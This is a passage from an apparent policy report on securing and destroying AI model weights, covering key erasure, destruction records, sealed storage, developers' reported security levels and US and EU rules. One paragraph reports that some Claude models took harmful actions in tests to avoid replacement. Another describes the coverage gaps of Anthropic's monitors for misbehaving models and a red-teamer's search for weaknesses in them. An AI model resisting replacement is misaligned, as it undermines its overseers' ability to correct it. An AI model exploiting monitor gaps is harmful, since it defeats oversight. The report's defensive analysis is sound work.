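Erasing weights by destroying their encryption key works only if no copy of the key and no decrypted copy of the weights survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard say not to use this method if someone stored the data before switching on encryption, or if nobody knows whether that happened, because unencrypted fragments may remain on the disk. They also distrust it where software keeps the keys in ordinary files, unless the organisation is confident it can find and destroy all of them.

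Backups of the keys are easy to overlook. If the key service makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 90 days, an administrator who erases a key today could still restore it next month. The erasure isn't complete until the last backup containing the key is deleted. If the developer has split the key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it, the developer has to destroy at least three shares, along with any copy of the key left on a machine where the holders once combined them.

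Each checkpoint needs its own encryption key. If 50 checkpoints share one key, destroying that key makes all 50 unreadable, so staff will put off destroying it while anyone still needs any of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer decides to destroy a 2 TB helpful-only checkpoint. The developer's register lists two encrypted replicas in the weight store, an encrypted backup on tape, cached copies on four servers, and a compressed copy held by an outside evaluator.

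Before destroying the encryption keys, staff block new copies and stop every job that uses the model. Otherwise, a server with decrypted weights in memory could still write the weights to disk.

| Copy | How to destroy it | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two encrypted replicas | Erase the wrapping key, then delete the files | A signed entry from the security module and a failed attempt to decrypt each replica | Another copy of the key |
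| Backup tape | Erase its separate key and burn the tape | The key entry, the tape's serial number and two signatures | A copy of the tape made earlier |
| Caches on four servers | Switch the servers off to empty their memory, then purge every local disk | A completion report and serial number for each disk | A faulty erase command, or a diagnostic file stored elsewhere |
| Evaluator's compressed copy | The evaluator purges or burns its disks while the developer's employee watches | A signed certificate from the evaluator and the employee | Other copies on the evaluator's systems |

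The failed attempt to decrypt a replica confirms only that the normal route no longer works. It would fail in the same way even if an administrator still had a copy of the key on a USB stick.

Cached copies of the weights on server disks take the most work to destroy. Erasing the encryption key has no effect on weights that a server has already decrypted, so each disk must be erased and needs its own completion report. Four servers with eight disks each need 32 reports. A developer that never lets servers write decrypted weights to disk avoids nearly all of this work.

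The evaluator's copy is the hardest one to confirm as destroyed, because the developer sees only what the evaluator chooses to show. A contract can require the evaluator to list its backups and admit an inspector, but this would do more to prevent an evaluator from overlooking a copy than from deliberately hiding one.

### What to write down

NIST's guide provides for a certificate for each device. In the draft, the certificate lists the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, how staff checked the result, and the name, title and signature of whoever checked it, with the date and place. A checkpoint also needs its own record, because one file may be spread over hundreds of disks, each of which may hold parts of many files. The record for the first replica in the example might look like this:

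| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Artefact and register entry | Helpful-only checkpoint, replica A, entry 1 |
| Hashes | One of the unencrypted weights, one of the encrypted file |
| Parent and known derivatives | The released model; one compressed copy |
| Location | Weight store, with a list of disk serial numbers |
| Reason and approval | Testing finished; names of two approvers |
| Legal check | No lawsuit or investigation requires the file |
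| Method and tool | Cryptographic erasure, with the module's model and software version |
| Keys | Identifier of each key, number of copies, and when each copy went |
| Time and place | 30 June, 14:10, main data centre |
| People | Who destroyed it and who watched, with both signatures |
| Check of the result | Module reported success; decryption failed |
| Copies still in existence | Backup tape; evaluator's copy, due 7 July |

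The last field is there so that nobody takes the record as proof that the whole model is gone. The legal check should come before the destruction, because deleting evidence that a court has ordered a company to keep can be an offence.

An insider could destroy a worthless disk of the same make and take the real one home. To prevent this, the two people who sign the record should read the serial number and compute the hash of the encrypted file themselves, immediately before they destroy the disk. They also need a trustworthy hash to compare it with. *Unlearning at Scale* acknowledges that its recorded hashes can't guard against a malicious operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash. Someone other than the person destroying the copy should therefore control the register entry that holds the hash. The finished record should go into the tamper-evident log.

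NIST's guide distinguishes verification, which checks whether the erase operation finished, from validation, which checks whether it was good enough for the data. If a technician demagnetised a flash disk without any error, the operation would pass verification but fail validation.

### The limit of any record

A destruction record can prove that someone destroyed a known copy, but not that no other copy exists. Better forms and more witnesses strengthen the evidence that the known copy was destroyed. They don't help rule out other copies, because nobody can witness the destruction of a copy they don't know about. Chandramouli and Hibbard make a similar point about devices. If an organisation loses track of them before they reach the place of destruction, its records can show that it erased particular devices, but not whether it erased all of them.

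The US government has long required two people to destroy secret cryptographic keys, one to do it and one to watch, with both signing the report. This makes it hard to pretend to destroy a key, but it doesn't remove copies made earlier. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling key lists to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. The spies photographed the lists, so the Soviets could have the keys even if the navy destroyed every original on schedule.

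Inventories of dangerous pathogens have the same weakness. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous ones must keep an inventory, record what they destroy and report losses. But a microbe can be grown from a small sample, much as a file can be copied, so a correct count of vials gives limited reassurance. Since the 1980s, only two laboratories had officially held smallpox virus. In 2014, staff found six forgotten vials of it, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health, and two of them contained live virus.

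The closest precedent for AI models comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete images and the algorithms built from them. The evidence of deletion under such orders is mostly the company's word, backed by legal penalties for lying. Such evidence is reasonable from a company that wants to stay in business, but it would mean little from a thief or a hostile state.

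### Proofs of erasure

Computer scientists have tried to verify deletion with a technical test instead of relying on a company's word. In a proof of secure erasure, one computer, the verifier, checks that another device has wiped its memory. In the simplest version described in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the verifier sends 1 GB of random numbers to a device with 1 GB of writable memory, and the device must send them all back. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of them had no room left for anything else.

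The device could keep its old data and still pass the test by sending the numbers to a second computer. Most protocols therefore assume that the device can't communicate with anyone but the verifier during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that communication with the second computer is relatively slow. The verifier times the replies, and a device that relies on a distant computer takes too long to answer. In a data centre, the second computer could be in the next rack on a very fast network, so staff would probably have to disconnect the server anyway.

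*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small devices of the kind found in sensors and household gadgets. The protocols worked, although they took several seconds on slower devices. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, and 2 TB of weights is about 4.5 million times that. The protocols are designed to remove hostile software, not to prevent erased data from being recovered in a laboratory.

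Many of the guarantees also cover only part of the memory. One older protocol can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of it. In an example that Gil-Pons and colleagues give for three newer protocols, a verifier uses 71 timed exchanges to check that a device with 8 kilobytes of memory has erased 90 per cent of it, and a cheating device has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Erasing 90 per cent may be enough to disable hostile software, but the remaining 10 per cent of a server with 20 TB of storage is 2 TB, enough to hold the whole checkpoint. To rule out even a copy compressed to 125 GB, the guarantee would have to cover more than 99.4 per cent of the storage.

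Even a perfect proof of erasure would cover only one device at one moment. The operator could have copied the weights to another disk the day before.

Scher and Thiergart describe AI chips that would occasionally record a hash of the weights held in their memory, ideally signed by the chip, and estimate that this technology is one to five years away. The records could help the developer find machines it needs to wipe by revealing servers that loaded the checkpoint without an entry in the register. They wouldn't cover older chips or reliably identify compressed copies.

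### Reasons to keep a checkpoint

Destruction is permanent, and people may still need an old checkpoint. Researchers can't check a published result about a model if its weights are gone. After an incident, investigators may need the exact version that caused it. A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or investigation, can cover the weights as well as emails and logs.

Anthropic has gone further. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and some users' attachment to them. The company also reports that in tests some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, and it hopes that preservation will make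 retirement less threatening to them. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objected that the company's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggested that it arrange for others to take over the weights until they are safe to release. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, says the company will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist. It makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. Handing the weights to a successor would add another organisation that has to guard them, at a time when Anthropic's security staff may be leaving.

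The promise may cover some of Anthropic's most dangerous checkpoints. Staff reportedly used the unreleased Model 2 heavily, which seems to count as significant internal use. The promise probably doesn't cover a helpful-only version that a few testers ran for a month, though the wording is ambiguous.

A developer can preserve a model without running it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, which means keeping decrypted weights on working servers. The risk is small for a model from March 2024, which open models have long since overtaken, but keeping a recent model with dangerous abilities available in this way would be much riskier.

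### Destruction or sealed storage

The risk of keeping a checkpoint is greatest when it is new. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of theft each year, and the harm a theft would do halves every year as open models catch up. If the harm in the first year is H, the expected harm from keeping the checkpoint forever is about

0.01 × H × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.02 × H.

Half of the total risk comes in the first year and only an eighth remains after the third, so destroying the checkpoint in year four would remove little of it. These rates are invented, and the danger could fade more slowly for biological abilities if open developers withhold them. Still, a rule that automatically deletes checkpoints after several years probably does less good than the people who adopt it expect. Destruction would help most in the early months, but that is also when researchers most want the file.

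Sealed offline storage is a compromise between destroying a checkpoint and keeping it readily accessible. The developer encrypts one copy, stores it on disks or tapes in a guarded vault with no network connection, and splits the key among people elsewhere.

| | Destroyed | Sealed offline | Ordinary weight store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote hacker | Finds nothing | Needs someone in the vault and the key | Has to defeat the access controls |
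| Recruited employees | Find nothing | Need the disks and three of five key holders | May need only one or two people |
| Government that can compel the owner | Gets nothing | Can demand the disks and the shares | Can demand the weights |
| Later need for the model | Retrain it, if possible | Reopen it in a day or so | Use it at once |

The first column applies only if no forgotten copy survives. Sealing a checkpoint in a vault also achieves little if its caches and compressed copies are still in use, so a developer that seals one copy has to destroy all the others as carefully as a developer that keeps none.

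Sealed storage needs some upkeep. Tapes and disks decay, so staff have to check them and occasionally move the data to new ones. They don't need the key for this, because they can compare the encrypted file's hash with the one in the register. Key holders also leave the company or lose their shares of the key. A developer that neglects the storage media or the key shares could destroy the checkpoint by accident.

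If the developer can retrain a helpful-only version in a few days, destroying it is usually better than keeping it once testing ends and no legal hold applies. The duty to protect weights under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also ends when they are securely deleted. For a released model that other people's research depends on, or a checkpoint that caused an incident, keeping one sealed copy preserves most of the benefit with a small fraction of the risk. If the danger later grows, for instance if a hostile government is about to seize the vault, the holders can still destroy three of the five shares within minutes, wherever they are.

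## How well developers are protected now, and what the rules require

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these defences a developer has in place. Companies have a good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of gaps would help a thief, but secrecy can also hide neglect. The public evidence comes mostly from press reports of security ratings and from the developers' own documents.

### The ratings reported in December 2026

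On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop organised crime and insiders. Reuters' summary, carried by Daily Sabah, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify them, and neither company immediately replied to its questions. If the ratings are right, both companies can probably keep out most criminals, but a capable state could steal their weights.

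Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, similarly told the Financial Times on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She may have been relying on the same assessments, so her remark is only partial confirmation. The newsletter writer attacksurfaceai estimated in 2026, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, that the leading companies were broadly at SL3.

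According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that stopping advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with governments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic also objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This claim needs some caution, because Reuters' summary doesn't mention it and Faisal writes for a small technology site.

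An outside assessment could rate a company too low because the assessors don't know about a control it keeps secret, or too high because they miss a forgotten backup or a shared password. It's also unclear what "just below" means, because RAND's levels are lists of measures and a company could fall short of SL3 by one measure or by a dozen.

The story appeared two days after the US government warned about AI discoveries that affect cryptography. Faisal points out that an adversary could steal such discoveries. A thief who had the model that made a discovery might not need to find the researchers' notes, because they could ask the model to try again.

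### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic's own statements support the main point of the ratings. The company calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a level on its own scale that doesn't match RAND's SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which was published on 14 August and describes events up to 15 July, ASL-3 security covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of new zero-days.

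SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it defends against may fall a little short of SL3 by its own account. Rosen and the newspaper's sources claim this.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard to a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. Eight days before the release, it had revised its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been an honest statement of what Anthropic could do, but a commitment is less reliable if a company can narrow it shortly before it takes effect. Critics have also questioned whether the standard protects against technicians at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models, who have physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights.

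The August report lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- two-party approval for access to weights
- a list of the only programs that may run
- hardware security keys
- checks on which devices may connect
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be
- a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate parts
- central monitoring for unusual activity
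- a block on sensitive operations from unapproved locations

Most of these controls belong to RAND's SL2 and SL3. Bandwidth limits appear at SL4, though RAND wants physical devices to enforce them. The list doesn't include confidential computing, which RAND also requires at SL4. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but in the public version it redacted the caveats and didn't identify which controls they concern. Readers therefore can't tell whether, for example, two-party approval applies to every copy of the weights.

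Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with weaker security than others, so there are more places to attack. It also thinks AI abilities are improving faster than defences, which would let more attackers use methods that only a few can use today.

Anthropic's monitoring is still some way from the "eyes on everything" state it wants. According to its August figures, one of the automated monitors that look for misbehaving AI models reads all the extended reasoning from the most common agent programs, while another samples only 0.2 per cent of a large remaining category of internal traffic in which models use tools. In February and March, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

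The blogger thezvi welcomed the report's candour but thought ASL-3 inadequate for a company that holds Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic's admission is probably the best public evidence about any developer's security, because a company gains little by understating its own security. Anthropic also says that no other leading developer can stop these attackers. It can't know its rivals' defences in detail, but none has publicly claimed otherwise.

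### What Anthropic has promised

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for the strongest models.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
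| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong case that theft won't make individuals or small teams much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Apply at least ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use | Security at roughly SL4 |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research and central logs of AI development | Security at roughly SL4, with controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

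Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the right-hand column unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to build stronger defences while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a reasonable argument against a pause that lasts years, but a much weaker one against measures that take little time or money, such as a shorter access list. A company could also use it to excuse almost any delay in improving security.

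The policy contains one stronger promise. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it wouldn't apply in a close race, when a theft might matter most.

The security level recommended in the last row also seems too low for its purpose. Developers are asked to show that theft won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states", but the suggested level is about SL4. A state would probably give top priority to stealing a model that could automate weapons research, and SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations.

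Outside checks on the policy are limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions another organisation to review whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the reviewers don't judge whether the security works. Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time. It hadn't requested one for the August report, and thezvi thought it should at least request one for the next report.

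Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. These employees can compare the claims with what they see at work and report violations anonymously under the policy. This may be a better check than the annual review, though most employees wouldn't know whether the weight store is secure.

### How other developers' promises compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 announcement of the rewritten policy, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Meta and xAI later published their own. The five frameworks differ a good deal in how clearly they identify which thieves the developer intends to stop.

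| Developer | Document | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, under ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No stated class of attacker; it lists types of security control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Recommends RAND levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities |
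| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | No stated class; protection against hacking as far as feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A motivated attacker who isn't a state |

None of these companies promises protection against a top-priority state operation. Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to test because it ties specific abilities to security levels: about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. But Google DeepMind, much like Anthropic, presents its levels as recommendations that work best if the whole industry adopts them. Meta's wording lets the company decide what is commercially practicable, while xAI's promise is clear but modest.

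A company with a vague security framework may still have good security. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in 2025 after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models. OpenAI moved important technology to offline computers, checked fingerprints at office doors and blocked unapproved outside internet connections. It also limited who knew about sensitive projects. For example, staff could discuss its o1 model in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. Some of these measures go beyond what OpenAI's framework spells out.

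In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve documents would have scored 52 per cent. The criteria cover all of risk management, from identifying dangers to the role of the board, so the scores are a poor measure of weight security. They also measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do.

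Companies often revise these frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. thezvi still takes the frameworks seriously but no longer expects companies to follow them to the letter. He thinks a company would change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that looked harmless, and would act cautiously if a model looked dangerous without crossing it. If he is right, a framework gives a fair idea of what a company intends but doesn't reliably predict what it will do under pressure.

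### The European Union's duty to protect models

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models that were on the market before then have until August 2027.

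The Act doesn't define "adequate", so most of the detail comes from the EU's code of practice. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code or in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. METR (2025) published a framework, based mainly on that chapter, that any developer can copy and adapt.

The code requires a developer to name the attackers its security aims to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. A developer with a model that states want would therefore find it hard to leave states off the list. But the code doesn't set a fixed security level such as SL4, and a developer can argue that its existing measures are enough.

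The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million. To assess how securely a company stores its model weights, the office would need skilled security staff, who are scarce and expensive.

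A developer that has signed the code must report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning about it. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The duty to report is less clear for a company that has not signed. The Act requires prompt reports of serious incidents, but it defines them by their results, such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure, and a theft may not cause any such harm for months.

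It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a model that never goes on sale. The code covers unsafeguarded versions of a released model, but the rules might not cover an entirely separate internal model such as Model 2.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must explain, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that accurately described weak protection would comply, although customers and journalists could read the description.

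The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as breaking the company's own framework or lying about it. This gives companies some reason to keep the promises in their frameworks modest. The fine is small for a developer with billions in revenue, and the embarrassment would probably matter more.

SB 53's reporting rules have a large gap for theft. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. The developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a foreign agency copied a checkpoint and used it quietly for espionage, the developer might not have to report the theft under either rule.

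New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report a theft of weights if it gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, so it probably has the same gap.

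To see the differences, suppose a developer sells a model in Europe and the United States and discovers on 1 March 2027 that a state has copied the model's weights, but nobody has been harmed yet.

| Rule | Report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | By 6 March | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Probably none | The Office of Emergency Services, if someone is later hurt |
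| New York's RAISE Act | Probably none | The new office, if the theft counts as an incident |

None of these reports would automatically become public. But a company listed on a US stock exchange must also publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the US attorney general allows a delay for national security. This rule will apply to Anthropic if it goes public as planned. The theft of a flagship model would almost certainly matter to investors, so the public might learn of it sooner through securities law than through the AI laws.

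Reporting a theft can give hospitals, software makers and governments some time to prepare for the model's misuse, though it can't bring the weights back. A 15-day delay is long for that purpose, because the criminals and spies in Anthropic's recent cases did much of their damage within hours or days.

### The export rule that never took effect

For a few months in 2025, the US government planned to control exports of model weights directly. In January, the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempting open-weight models. A company would have needed a licence to send the covered weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from the United States and a group of close allies.

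Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Critics had argued that the wider rule, which also limited exports of AI chips, was too complicated and would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

The rule would have done little to stop thieves directly, because they would have ignored its licensing requirements. It would have improved security mainly by limiting where companies could legally store weights, leaving fewer foreign data centres for thieves to attack. No equally specific rule has replaced it. US prosecutors can still use the laws on trade secrets, espionage and hacking after a theft, but these laws don't specify how a developer should guard a checkpoint.

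The government can still intervene without such a rule. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Allied government agencies, banks and large companies lost access, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, although the institute had access to Mythos 5 again by late July. The order restricted who could use the models but didn't make the weights more secure.

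### Whether a company can hold off a determined state

The laws leave open whether developers should try to reach SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI improved quickly, sufficient security would require companies to invest much more than they were on course to, starting immediately. In a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team made much the same criticism, but thought the problem could be solved with enough work.

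Others doubt that any private company can do it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's February announcement, says the company had found that it might be impossible to meet its own higher security levels alone. The summary cites RAND's judgement that companies would need help from national security agencies.

A developer at SL3 is vulnerable even to a state's ordinary operations. To steal from a developer at SL4, a state would probably have to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up another target. Moving from SL3 to SL4 might therefore prevent more thefts than the much harder move to SL5, at least until a model becomes one of the few things a state wants most.

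SL5 would also take a long time to reach, since the tamper-resistant hardware alone may be years away. Most of today's checkpoints will probably be out of date before anyone can protect them at SL5, so the work would mainly protect later, more dangerous models. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft SL5 standard, reasons this way and wants developers to start now on the slowest parts, such as buildings and hardware, so that they can reach SL5 later if they need to.

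### What security would cost in research speed

Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, and that this could slow model development. Nobody has published a measurement of how much these steps would slow it.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the slowdown matters. Take a developer that is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and assume that SL5 would slow its research by a fifth. It would lose

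0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months

of its lead each year, and the whole lead in 20 months. A theft by that rival would cost it the four months at once. If the lead were all that mattered, SL5 would be worth the cost only if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least

2.4 ÷ 4 = 60 percentage points.

With a slowdown of 5 per cent, the figure falls to 15 points. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of the security itself, but they suggest that a company that cares only about staying ahead will rarely choose SL5 unless better tools make the slowdown small.

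The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a stolen model helped somebody cause an epidemic, the developer would bear only a small part of the loss. This is the usual argument for regulation. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, made a version of it to the Financial Times, saying that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". A rule that bound all the leading developers would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage, since each would slow down by a similar amount. It wouldn't bind developers in a country that refused to join, and American officials worry most about those developers.

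Limiting SL5 to a few unreleased checkpoints would cost much less, but a model that serves millions of customers from dozens of data centres would lack that protection and may be just as valuable to a thief.

### Help from governments and control by them

Governments have resources that companies can't buy. Rosen wants the US government to share specialist security expertise and classified assessments of foreign threats. A warning that a particular supplier works for a foreign intelligence service could protect a developer better than another layer of security software. Government agencies can also vet staff more thoroughly than employers can, and they have long experience of guarding secrets from other states.

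The US government's own security record is mixed. IBTimes UK reports that the head of the NSA said Mythos had broken into almost all US classified systems within hours. The claim is second-hand and includes no details of the test. If it is even roughly right, a developer that copied the government's methods wouldn't be safe from an attacker with a similar model.

Closer cooperation would also give the government more power over the models. An agency that vets the staff, runs the network and supplies the hardware could take the weights, or decide who may use them. RAND's levels assume a secret attacker, so they offer little protection here. The June order showed how quickly a government can cut off other countries even without holding the weights. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said afterwards that every nation would be asking what it needed to achieve sovereignty. Some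 may build their own models, which would create more weights to guard, possibly in places with weaker security. Writing about Anthropic's plans, thezvi argues that good security against theft does nothing to stop a model's rightful holders from gathering too much power.

Some kinds of help carry much less of this risk than others. An agency can share warnings, test a data centre's defences or check a job applicant's background without getting a login to the weight store or a share of a decryption key. Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, and countries to keep their standards consistent. Such a body could also inspect the security of weights. If it reported to a court or a legislature as well as to ministers, a government would find it harder to turn an inspection into a seizure. No country has yet set up such a body with the staff and legal powers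 to inspect a frontier developer's weight store.
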